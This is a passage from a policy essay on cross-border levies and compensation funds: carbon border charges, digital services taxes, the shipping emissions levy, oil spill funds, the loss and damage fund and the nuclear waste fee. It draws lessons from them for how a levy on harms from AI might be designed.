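American policy has since moved below what the formula predicts. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a memorandum of May 5, 2025, Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies that the government no longer maintained a standard estimate. He expected them to need one in "few to none" of their decisions. He told them to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute requires it, to look only at effects inside the United States unless the law demands more, and to avoid putting a dollar value on the harm, because he thought the estimates too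 uncertain.

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the climate standards for vehicles and the scientific finding that supported them. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set emission standards in response to global climate change, according to Pillion's *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report* (2026). President Trump said the repeal would save Americans $1.3 trillion. The government's analysis put the costs at between hundreds of billions of dollars and more than $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026).

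The formula therefore fits only Trump's first term. Obama and Biden counted harm to foreigners in full, and the present administration counts hardly any harm, whether to foreigners or Americans. Since no law fixed the choice, each new president could reverse it within months. If an AI tax depended on an official estimate of harm, its rate could swing in the same way.

### Relocation and the European border charge

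A country that taxes a harmful activity may find that some of it moves abroad. In climate policy, economists call this carbon leakage. Suppose that for every ten units a country stops at home, four new ones start elsewhere and do the same harm. The tax then prevents only six units of harm for every ten units of business the country gives up. With L for the fraction that moves, a selfish country charges:

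t = s × D × (1 − L)

The country that bears 26 percent of a $100 harm would cut its tax from $26 to $15.60.

The European Union makes its power plants and factories buy permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. A permit costs about €70 to €80 a ton, according to ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026). The EU produces about a sixth of the world's output, so the formula predicts a price of at most $63, a sixth of the Biden administration's highest estimate of $380. Concern for foreigners may explain only part of the difference, since Europeans also want to import less fuel, but European voters have still accepted a charge well above the harm to themselves.

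The EU charges for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, to keep steelmakers from moving away. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and came into full force on January 1, 2026. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions. If making a ton of Indian steel emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide and the permit price is €75, the bill is €150. European steelmakers still receive some permits free, so importers get a matching reduction until the free permits end in 2034.

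The importer can also subtract any carbon price the producer has paid. If India charged €10 for each ton of carbon dioxide, it would collect €20 on the ton of steel and the European bill would fall to €130. An exporting country that taxes its own producers can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

European governments and the European Parliament passed the law, and Indian steelworkers had no vote on it. The revenue stays in Europe, and the European Commission has proposed sending three quarters of it to the EU's common budget and leaving the rest with national governments. The law requires the importer to pay, but ETV Bharat reports that exporters bear the cost by accepting lower prices. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, has warned that Europe's cost of living will rise, according to 24tv.ua's *Індія кинула виклик Євросоюзу* (2026). Both can be partly true, but the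 more Europeans pay, the weaker the complaint that Europe is making foreigners pay its tax.

India and South Africa also object that Europe imposed its own carbon price on them without their agreement. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) attributes much of the criticism to this. Developing countries also argue that a border charge, which places the same demands on a steel mill in Odisha as on one in Germany, conflicts with a principle of climate treaties called common but differentiated responsibilities. Under that principle, rich countries should do more because they have emitted more in the past and can better afford to cut back.

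The EU's carbon border tax costs India little overall, but the cost falls mostly on iron and steel, which make up 90 percent of the exports that face the charge. Those exports equal only 0.2 percent of the country's output. An Indian research group estimates that the charge will act like a tax of 20 to 35 percent on some metals, according to The Indian Express's *US begins probe into EU's carbon border tax* (2026).

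Larger powers have objected too. A World Trade Organization panel has been examining Russia's complaint since September 25, 2026 (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). In October the US trade office opened an investigation, often a first step towards retaliation. The office criticised the penalty the EU adds when an importer uses standard emission figures instead of a company's own data. In August 2025, the EU had already promised the United States more flexibility for small businesses. India then negotiated a clause that could entitle it to the same concessions, so American pressure may lower India's bill.

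The charge has survived so far, but importers have not yet paid any of it. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) gives February 2027 as the date certificates go on sale.

A border charge could also stop customers from avoiding an AI tax by switching to foreign models. If the United States taxed its developers, it could charge the same rate on Chinese models sold to American customers. Japan could charge for cyberattacks by taxing American AI services and subtracting any tax the developer had already paid in the United States. Congress would then have a reason to pass its own tax, because otherwise Japan would collect the money.

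A border charge would work less well for AI than for steel. AI harm has no agreed unit like the ton of carbon. The charge would also cover only sales inside the country that imposes it, so Japan could not tax a subscription sold to a thief in a third country. And when a company downloads a free open-weight model, there is no sale to tax at the border.

### American pressure on foreign taxes

Canada's digital services tax shows how a powerful home country can respond when others tax its companies. The tax would have taken 3 percent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million a year, backdated to 2022. The first payment was due on June 30, 2025. The Friday before, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada and called the tax a "blatant attack", according to Zawya's *Canada rescinds digital services tax in bid to advance trade talks* (2025).

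Canada gave way that Sunday night, announcing that it would withdraw its digital services tax in anticipation of a trade deal that both sides hoped to reach by July 21 (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*, 2025).

The concession seems to have gained Canada little. Parliament formally repealed the tax in March 2026, but American tariffs continued. In August Canada ended the talks, partly over American demands about rules for online content. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that he still would not bring the tax back, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says he won’t backtrack on digital services tax, streamers’ CanCon payments* (2026). Western Standard's *Petition calls on Carney government to restore $3.7 billion Google tax* (2026) reports that when an opposition member asked the trade minister to name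 one American concession, he did not name any. It also quotes a 2025 White House fact sheet: "Only America should be allowed to tax American firms."

Such threats work because a tariff can cost a country more than its tax brings in. The user country in the earlier comparison collected $60 million a year from a 3 percent tax on a developer's sales. Suppose it also sells $2 billion of goods a year to the United States, and a 10 percent American tariff forces its exporters to cut their prices by 5 percent. The exporters would lose $100 million a year. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on countries that tax American digital companies, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026).

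France, Italy and Austria kept their taxes despite earlier threats. They are harder to punish individually because EU members negotiate trade as a bloc. Canada, by contrast, sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024.

In November 2026 European leaders discussed an EU-wide digital levy. António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed charging companies with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe. The United States objected at once, but the plan may fail because of opposition within the EU. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* explains that a new EU tax needs the agreement of every member, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European offices, is firmly against it.

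The threats may also be becoming less effective. *'Tide is turning'* (Chapman, 2026) reports diplomats as saying that many European governments had become less wary of a clash after Trump's party lost the midterm elections. They also felt that much of what they feared had already happened. A threat changes a government's decision only if giving in prevents the punishment, and Canada's experience suggests that it may not.

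### The exemption from the minimum tax

The United States also won an exemption from part of the 15 percent global minimum tax on large multinationals. Suppose an American company books $1 billion of profit in a tax haven that charges 5 percent, so another $100 million in tax is needed to reach the minimum. The haven can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax, followed by the parent company's country, under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the company operates can divide it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

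American officials argued that their companies already faced enough minimum taxes. Accounting Today's *OECD finalizes agreement on global minimum tax* lists these as a 15 percent tax on companies with at least $1 billion in profits and a 12.6 to 14 percent tax on foreign profits. The officials could also threaten retaliation, because a draft of Trump's 2025 tax bill included a "revenge tax" on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. In June 2025 the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the provision.

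The wider group of more than 145 countries adopted a "side-by-side" arrangement on January 5, 2026 (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). For fiscal years that begin in 2026 or later, American corporate groups are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. They still owe domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). In the example, the haven may collect the $100 million, but if it doesn't, France and Kenya can't collect any of it.

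US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* defends the exemption on the grounds that the United States has sovereignty over the worldwide operations of its companies, while other countries have sovereignty over business within their own borders. This principle could allow countries to tax AI where people use it, because a sale to a customer in Nairobi is arguably business in Kenya. The administration's attacks on digital services taxes suggest that it doesn't accept this reading.

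### The shipping levy

The closest thing to a global tax on harm is a planned charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Ships cause almost 3 percent of the world's emissions, many of them on the high seas, where no country has the right to tax. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency with 176 members, sets common rules for ships. In 2023 its members agreed to cut shipping's net emissions to zero by about 2050.

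Pacific island states, which rising seas may make uninhabitable, wanted a flat levy of $150 on every ton of shipping emissions. They settled for a compromise, the Net-Zero Framework, which applies to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage. Those ships produce over 85 percent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

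The framework sets two limits on how much greenhouse gas a ship may emit per unit of energy it uses, and both tighten every year. For 2028, the stricter limit was 17 percent below the 2008 average, and the looser one was 4 percent below it. A ship that exceeds a limit has to buy "remedial units", at $100 a ton for emissions between the two limits and $380 a ton for emissions above the looser one.

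A ship that emits 10,000 tons in 2028 with fuel as dirty as the 2008 average pays nothing on the first 8,300 tons, $130,000 on the next 1,300 and $152,000 on the last 400. The total of $282,000 is about $28 per ton emitted. Under the islands' flat levy, the same ship would have paid $1.5 million.

The money would go to a new fund, which would reward owners of very clean ships and help developing countries clean up their shipping and cope with the effects of the rules. That help matters to remote islands because shipowners would pass on some of the cost through freight charges, and islands import much of their food.

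Governments approved the draft framework on April 11, 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Nearly 80 percent of the countries voting supported it, and formal adoption required two thirds. No country, including the United States, had a veto.

The United States then threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge, according to Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026). When governments met in October 2025 to adopt the framework, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, EU members with large shipping industries, abstained.

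The plan seemed to recover during 2026. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that it had come through a round of talks ending in early September largely intact. But delegates failed to settle their differences in five more days of negotiation in late November, and on November 30 they abandoned the session at which they might have adopted the plan.

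The meeting ended on December 4, 2026 without a carbon price. Most countries supported the basic design, but a handful prevented agreement, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) reports that an observer from a German environmental group counted the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the opponents. Panama and Liberia run two of the world's largest ship registries. The United States instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would also have covered liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel.

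Delegates approved a weaker text as a basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two important changes. A single limit would replace the two limits at first and be split in two later, with the numbers left open. Shipowners that missed the limit could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return on the investment. An owner who earned a normal return would pay no penalty. A delegate told Carbon Brief that owners would choose profitable projects and that small islands would benefit last.

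Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting that October. The rules take effect 16 months after adoption, so a charge could begin in 2029 at the earliest. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) gives 2030 as the first year ships might have to comply. Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, has said his country may take the issue to the International Court of Justice.

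As designed, the framework meets many of the demands of the all-affected principle. Exposed countries had the same vote as rich ones, polluters would pay, and some of the money would go to people whom climate change harms. But it has not yet raised any money. A similar levy on AI would probably face stronger opposition, because the developers are based in the countries that could block it with threats. Part of the shipping industry supported the framework. German shipowners, for example, backed common rules because the EU and Britain already impose similar ones on them. AI developers might support a worldwide levy for the same reason, but only after some large markets had begun to charge them.

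### The duty not to harm other states

Tuvalu would rely on the rule of international law that a state must not let activities on its territory seriously harm another state. The classic case concerns a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose sulphur fumes drifted over the border and damaged farms in Washington State. Nearly all the victims were American, so under the formula Canada would have charged the smelter almost nothing. The two countries agreed to let a tribunal decide. Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932 and $78,000 for damage in the next few years, and in 1941 the tribunal set limits on the smelter's fumes.

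The International Court of Justice applied the idea more widely in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the court confirmed that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies.

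The duty is one of due diligence. A state must make a serious effort to prevent foreseeable harm, but it does not break the law merely because harm occurs. What counts as a serious effort depends on how grave the risk is and what the state can do.

The argument for extending the duty to AI starts from the Albanian case, which did not involve pollution. The US government knows that criminals misuse American models, because the developers publish warnings about it, and it can regulate those developers. If it did nothing while a model on its territory made attacks on Japanese hospitals much easier, Japan could claim that the US had failed to make a serious effort to prevent the harm.

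The United States could reasonably reply that a thief in a third country chose to commit the crime, and that the government there has a more direct duty to stop it. It could also cite the articles on preventing cross-border harm that the United Nations' International Law Commission drafted in 2001, which are limited to harm through "physical consequences". They would cover an engineered virus but not lost jobs in Manila, and probably not stolen data.

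*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) derives a similar duty from the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason for states to delay preventing grave and irreversible harm. It concludes that states must already act against the risk that AI could cause human extinction. This argument suits a danger whose probability nobody knows, and it avoids the problem of the thief because people can lose control of an AI without anyone committing a crime.

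But Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires. The right to life also protects foreigners less than it first appears to. The UN's human rights committee thinks a state must respect the lives of people abroad whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably, but the United States has long maintained that the main human rights treaty it has joined applies only on its own territory. Even on that view, the US government would owe its own residents most of the same precautions against extinction, because extinction would kill them too.

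Even if the duty covers AI, a state can meet it without a tax, for example by testing models and forbidding the release of dangerous ones. The closest legal support for a levy comes from principles that the same commission adopted in 2006. Under these, operators of hazardous activities should promptly compensate victims in any country, and industries should set up funds for claims too large for one operator. The principles are not binding and cover the same physical harms as the 2001 articles.

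Japan also could not force the United States into the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The People's Republic of China has never given a general acceptance. Canada paid for damage from the Trail smelter because it had agreed to arbitration with the United States, whose own factories also sent smoke across the border.

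### Which levies last

The table compares the cross-border charges as they stood in early December 2026.

| Charge | Who decides | Who receives the money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| French digital services tax | France | France | In force, under American threat |
| Canadian digital services tax | Canada | Canada | Repealed before anyone paid |
| EU border charge | EU governments and the European Parliament | European treasuries | In force, with first payments in 2027 |
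| Domestic top-up tax on American groups | The country where they book the profit | The same country | In force where adopted |
| Other countries' top-up taxes on American groups | Each country, under common rules | The country that collects | Given up from 2026 |
| Shipping levy | IMO members | An international fund | Undecided |

The charges that lasted all apply to something inside the collecting government's territory, such as a sale in Paris, a shipment of steel to Hamburg or a profit booked in Dublin. A company can avoid the charge only by giving up that business. Kenya has little leverage of this kind, because a developer could leave its market and lose almost nothing. The EU has far more, since few developers would give up 450 million fairly rich customers.

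Canada's tax also applied to sales at home, but Canada did not have enough weight in trade to withstand retaliation. A group of smaller countries could partly make up for this by adopting the same AI levy on the same day, so that the United States would have to retaliate against all of them at once. They would still have to stay united, and the October 2025 vote on shipping shows how quickly a majority can dissolve under threats.

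It also helps if the home country can collect the money itself, as it can under the EU's border charge. American companies won their exemption from the minimum tax partly because the United States had minimum taxes of its own. But if an AI levy worked this way, the revenue would go to the United States or China instead of to the countries where the victims live.

Each surviving charge also benefits groups at home, who defend it. European steelmakers want protection from cheaper imports, and finance ministries want revenue. The shipping fund would have helped mainly poor countries and the owners of clean ships, and neither group could offer undecided governments much protection against American sanctions. A levy whose revenue all went abroad would have even fewer defenders in the country that had to pass it.

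These are only six charges, and most of their difficulties came from one American administration that was unusually hostile to foreign taxes. A different administration might tolerate a European levy on AI, or even propose a joint one. The first payments under the EU's border charge in February 2027 and the IMO's meeting that October will provide better evidence.

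## Whether money raised for people without a vote reaches them

The revenue from every cross-border charge now in force goes to the governments that collect it, as the matching principle would predict. But governments have also created levies and funds to benefit people who can't vote on them, and four of these show how much of the money reaches those people.

### Oil spills

When a tanker spills oil, its owner has to pay for the damage even if the crew did nothing wrong, but usually only up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay victims whose losses exceed that limit. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has about 120 member states, which have one vote each and decide every year how much to collect.

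The money comes from companies. As IOPC Funds (2025) explain, anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year has to contribute, at the same rate per tonne:

charge per tonne = total to be collected / tonnes received by contributors in all member states

For a large spill, the Fund bases companies' bills on the oil they received in the year before it, so they can't reduce their bills by importing less afterwards.

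In November 2002 the tanker Prestige broke in two off north-western Spain and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which reached the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. The Fund levied £119 million for the spill in four rounds between 2004 and 2014. The first round levied £75 million on about 1.36 billion tonnes of oil, or 5.5 pence a tonne, and the four rounds together came to 8.8 pence a tonne. A refinery that had received 10 million tonnes in 2001 therefore paid about £876,000, on oil worth more than £1 billion. Japanese and South Korean refineries paid too, although they had nothing to do with the ship and Spanish fishermen had no vote in Japan or South Korea.

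The Fund caps total compensation for a single spill, including the shipowner's share. In 2002 the cap was 135 million IMF Special Drawing Rights, or about €171.5 million. In 2017 a Spanish court put the losses at more than €1.5 billion, so the cap covered about 11% of them. The court's figure included moral and environmental damage that the Fund doesn't cover, so the Fund paid a larger share of the losses it recognises. When claims exceed the cap, every victim receives the same percentage of their claim. Spain's government compensated many fishermen itself and then claimed on the Fund, but Spanish taxpayers still bore much of the cost.

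Governments had already agreed to a higher ceiling when the Prestige sank. According to IAPH, an association of ports, the ceiling rose to 203 million SDR on November 1, 2003, less than a year after the sinking and too late to apply to it. A supplementary fund later raised the total to 750 million SDR, about £767 million, for the smaller group of countries that joined it.

If the Fund collects too much, it returns the rest to the companies. After the Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999, the Fund levied £118 million and gave back £51.2 million. It can also collect quickly. The Marine Honour spilled oil in Singapore in June 2024, and companies had to pay the first £30 million by the following March. Poorer countries also benefit. The Fund has levied £25 million for the Princess Empress, which sank off the Philippines in 2023, and companies in other countries owe nearly all of it.

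The *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* (1992) lets victims sue the Fund in the courts of the country where the damage occurred, and courts in other member states have to recognise the judgment. Spanish fishermen could therefore enforce a claim to money from companies they had no power to tax.

But the levy does little to prevent spills. A refinery that hires the safest tankers pays as much per tonne as one that hires the least safe, so any pressure to take care has to come from safety rules, insurers and the shipowner's liability.

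### Climate damage

Governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage at the 2022 climate summit in Egypt, after years of pressure from developing countries. It is meant to help those countries recover from the effects of climate change, such as floods and rising seas. Many of the people it is for did almost nothing to cause the damage, but rich countries accepted the fund only on the understanding that it did not involve liability or compensation. All contributions are voluntary, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), a project that tracks climate aid.

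Developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on the board and developed countries hold 12. The board tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, a decision needs four fifths of the votes. The countries that need the money therefore have a majority but can't pass a decision alone. The board can't make anyone contribute, so these countries have no power over how much money comes in.

By November 2026 governments had pledged $822 million to the UN's Loss and Damage Fund, but it had paid out nothing, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). In March, Climate Funds Update counted $446 million paid in out of $817 million pledged. Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* puts contributions that month at $629.7 million, which may include money that governments had signed agreements to give but had not yet paid.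 The United Arab Emirates pledged the most, $100 million, followed by Germany with $98.4 million. The United States pledged $17.5 million under President Biden and left the fund's board in 2025.

Delay also costs money. Third World Network reports that one member complained at a July 2026 board meeting about $6 million lost to exchange rate changes. The fund expected further payments on old pledges to continue until 2028.

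Countries sent the fund 176 requests, worth $2.8 billion, for a start-up programme of $250 million. By July the staff considered only the projects from Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti to be ready. The board put off its first awards, worth $92 million in total, until December.

Nepal was promised money sooner, after an avalanche of rock and ice on August 26, 2026 caused floods that killed more than 1,300 people, according to The Indian Express' *Nepal becomes first beneficiary of global funding for loss & damage*. Nepal and other developing countries pressed the fund's board to hold an emergency meeting, and in October it provisionally set aside $20 million, the most it allows for one request. That would cover less than 1 percent of the losses, which Nepal's government put at $2.69 billion or more. All the pledges the fund has ever received would cover less than a third. Nepal also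 had to submit a formal application for the board to consider in December. At the end of November, disaster-hit countries were still waiting for support, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026).

ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026) blames much of the delay on the World Bank, which houses the fund. The fund's two chairs stress how little money it has. A shortage can't explain why the fund had paid out none of the $446 million it held, so procedures must be part of the problem. But even with perfect procedures, most of the $2.8 billion in requests would go unfunded, and governments have no obligation to provide the rest.

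### A tax on airline tickets

In July 2006, France began taxing airline tickets to help people abroad. At first the tax ranged from €1 for an economy seat within Europe to €40 for a long-haul business seat. Most of the money went to Unitaid, an international body that pays for medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries. Several other countries introduced similar taxes.

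The French parliament sets the tax. Airlines owe it for each passenger leaving France by air, except those changing planes there, according to Transport & Environment's *Note médias*. Passengers seem to bear it. FNAUT's *Taxe de solidarité sur les billets d'avion (TSBA)* (2025), a paper from a French passengers' group, reports that in late 2024 several airlines began charging customers for an expected increase before parliament had passed it.

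For years the money reached people who had no vote in France. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that ticket taxes had raised an early total of $2.5 billion for Unitaid. It also reports that Unitaid had paid for 330 million malaria treatments and 20 million mosquito nets, and that the price of HIV drugs for children had fallen by 80 percent. The treatments are hard to dispute, but other buyers and cheaper manufacturing may have contributed to the fall in price.

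France later directed the money through a development fund outside the main state budget. Parliament capped the fund's share of the ticket tax at €210 million a year, and the fund also received part of a tax on financial transactions. *Financements innovants* (2025) lists Gavi, which supplies vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria among those that benefited. It is by Amis du Fonds mondial Europe, a group that campaigns for this kind of funding.

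The share for people abroad shrank as parliament found other uses for the tax:

| Period | Tax on an economy seat within Europe | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €1 | Development, mainly Unitaid |
| 2020–2024 | €2.63 | €1.13 for development, up to the yearly cap, and €1.50 for transport in France |
| Since March 2025 | €7.40 | No share reserved for development; mostly French public spending |

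The 2025 finance law abolished the development fund and ended its share of the tax, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale. Passengers now pay almost three times as much, and none of it has to go to patients abroad. The reason was partly technical, since the change stems from a 2021 law on public finances, according to another amendment. France can still pay for medicines abroad from its general budget, but the programmes now compete with French schools and hospitals for money every year, and in 2025 France cut its aid budget by more than a third. Deputies from several parties have proposed restoring the old arrangement, but patients in Cameroon can't vote for them or sue France for the money.

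### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel can remain dangerous for up to a million years. In 1982 the US Congress made the federal government responsible for burying it and required the companies that produce it to pay for this. From April 1983 the companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. They passed the fee on to customers, so a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power in a year paid $10.

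The government was supposed to start taking the utilities' nuclear waste by January 31, 1998. Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to consider for permanent storage, but Nevada opposed it. The Obama administration stopped the project, and the utilities kept paying for permanent storage even though none was being built.

The law also required the energy secretary to check every year whether the fee was too high or too low. In 2012 a federal appeals court told the department to do this properly. The department replied that the fund might end up from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion over. In *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, Judge Silberman (2013) called the range "absolutely useless". The court ordered the secretary to ask Congress to set the fee at zero until the government either followed the existing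 law or had a new plan. Collection stopped on May 16, 2014.

The government had warned that stopping the fee could shift the cost to future electricity customers. Silberman accepted this but answered that any change in the fee raises the same question of fairness between generations. The ruling is a sensible reading of the law, since nobody can tell whether a fee covers the cost of an unknown plan. Still, the people who will live with the waste could not bring a case, as the utilities could to protect their money.

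The fund's balance has kept growing. These totals come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*:

| 1983 to September 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Received from nuclear utilities | 21.8 |
| Interest and other income | 37.3 |
| Received from the government for military waste | 3.8 |
| Spent, mostly on Yucca Mountain | 11.5 |
| Balance | 51.4 |

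In fiscal 2025 the fund earned $1.9 billion, and the department spent $22 million on the waste programme.

In *Nuclear Waste Fund*, testimony to Congress, Bearden (2015) explains that the Department of Energy can spend the fund's balance only after Congress approves it, and that this spending counts against the same limits as other programmes. The fund holds its savings in US government bonds, so the Treasury has used the cash and will have to raise it through taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere when the department needs it back. Later taxpayers will therefore bear much of the cost, unless the fees led earlier governments to borrow less from other lenders. A savings fund that invests abroad, like Norway's, avoids this problem.

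Taxpayers are also paying for the missed deadline. Utilities sued over the cost of storing the waste themselves, and by late 2015 the government had paid them $5.3 billion from general revenue. *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld another $145 million for the owners of three closed plants. The Fox News opinion article *America can't duck and cover from Washington's nuclear waste disposal failure* cites an audit that put taxpayers' liability at $44.5 billion.

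About 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel remained at the power plants in May 2026, and the amount grows by about 2,200 tons a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). In July the department named five states as finalists for new nuclear sites that might include a permanent store. POWER's commentary *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices* warns that the government may first spend the money on extracting reusable material from the waste. But the government's accounts still show the money and the waste is in secure storage, so a later government could use the fund as Congress intended.

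### Why some of the money arrived

| | Oil pollution funds | Loss and damage fund | French ticket tax | Nuclear Waste Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member governments | Each donor decides what to give, and the board decides how to spend it | French parliament | US Congress |
| Who pays | Companies that receive oil | Mainly rich governments | Airlines and their passengers | Nuclear utilities and their customers |
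| Who should benefit | Spill victims in member states | Developing countries | Patients in poor countries | People who will live with the waste |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until 2014 |
| Can they enforce a claim in court? | Yes | No | No | No, though utilities can |
| Can they prove the harm? | Usually | The damage, but rarely who caused it | They don't have to | Most of it lies in the future |
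| Result | Payment up to a ceiling | No payments by mid-November 2026 | Medicines for years, then no reserved share | $11.5 billion spent and no permanent store |

Money raised for people without a vote sometimes reaches them. For almost two decades, patients in Africa received medicines funded by a French tax, and Filipino victims of an oil spill can claim money from refineries in other countries.

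A vote is not enough to ensure that money reaches the people it is meant for. Developing countries have a majority on the board of the climate loss and damage fund, but they can only vote on how to spend what others choose to give. Making payment compulsory is not enough either. American electricity customers had to pay for nuclear waste disposal for 31 years, and the government still has nowhere to bury the waste.

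A right to sue better explains whether the money reaches the people it was raised for. Spill victims can take the oil fund to court, so member governments can't spend the money on something else. The utilities had enforceable rights over nuclear waste, and they got an end to the fee and billions in damages. French law gave patients abroad no such right, and an ordinary budget eliminated their share.

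However, governments may have granted spill victims enforceable rights partly because doing so was cheap. Even the Prestige spill cost companies less than 9 pence a tonne. Many countries that import oil also have coastlines, so they might need the fund one day. Rich countries refused to accept liability for climate change, where they faced much larger claims and had less to gain. A right to sue might therefore protect people who are owed modest sums, but governments might never grant one to people who are owed trillions.

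### AI harms that resemble an oil spill

A cyberattack on a hospital resembles a spill in that it has a date and a victim, and it leaves the hospital with bills for repairing its computers. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems by mistake is even more like a spill, because there may be no criminal involved and investigators may be able to find out who was running the agent.

An AI fund modelled on the oil fund could also help victims who can't sue because they can't identify who caused the harm. The oil fund can pay a victim who shows that the oil came from a tanker, even if nobody identifies the ship or the oil's owner. An AI fund could likewise require a hospital to prove that its attackers used AI, but not which developer's model they used. All developers, or all large customers, would share the cost.

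Proving even that much would often be hard. Chemists can match oil on a beach with oil from a ship, but a stolen medical record looks the same whether or not the thief had help from a model. Investigators might find evidence in a developer's records of how customers used its model, but there would be no such records if the thief ran an open-weight model on a private computer. A fund could avoid the question by covering every serious cyberattack, but then AI companies would pay for thefts that had nothing to do with AI.

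The oil levy also applies where oil arrives rather than where it comes from, and the 1992 Fund works even though neither the United States nor mainland China belongs to it. A group of other countries could similarly charge large business customers for the AI services they buy. If those customers spent $50 billion a year and victims in the member countries proved losses of $500 million, the charge would be 1 percent, and a bank that spent $20 million on AI would pay $200,000. Developers might bear part of the charge if they had to lower their prices to keep the customers.

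Such a fund would suit poor countries better than taxes that follow sales. In the earlier example, a country with 0.02 percent of a developer's sales lost $50 million to attacks and collected only $375,000 under Amount A. If its companies accounted for the same share of spending in the fund, they would contribute $100,000, and its victims could claim the full $50 million. With a ceiling of $250 million, the fund would pay half of each claim, so the victims would receive $25 million. But American victims would get nothing unless the United States joined. Developers would also have no more reason to take care than refineries do, unless the fund charged less for models with better safeguards.

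### AI harms that do not

The cause of a lost job is much harder to prove than the cause of a spill. A clerk in Manila can prove that she lost her job, but if her employer also faced a recession and new competitors, she may not be able to show that software was the reason. Millions of people might also have similar claims, and governments would fear a bill with no limit, as rich countries did with climate damage. Harm from AI's contribution to climate change is also hard to trace, since no flood victim can link the damage to one data centre.

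For these harms, governments could set aside a fixed share of revenue and pay it out by a simple formula, such as an equal amount for each person in the poorest countries, without anyone having to prove anything. But a national parliament could take the money back, as France's did, so the promise would be safer in a treaty that gave other governments a right to enforce it.

If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, a payment at the oil funds' highest ceiling would cover about 0.1% of it. A levy that funded prevention would do more good, but it might run into the same problems as the nuclear fee. If the law required an agency to show each year that the levy matched the risk, an honest agency would have to give a very wide range, and developers could ask a court to stop the levy. Congress could avoid this by fixing the rate in law, at least until the estimates improve. It could also let the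 agency spend the revenue on safety research and testing as it comes in, without waiting for another vote or for one large project that a single state could block.
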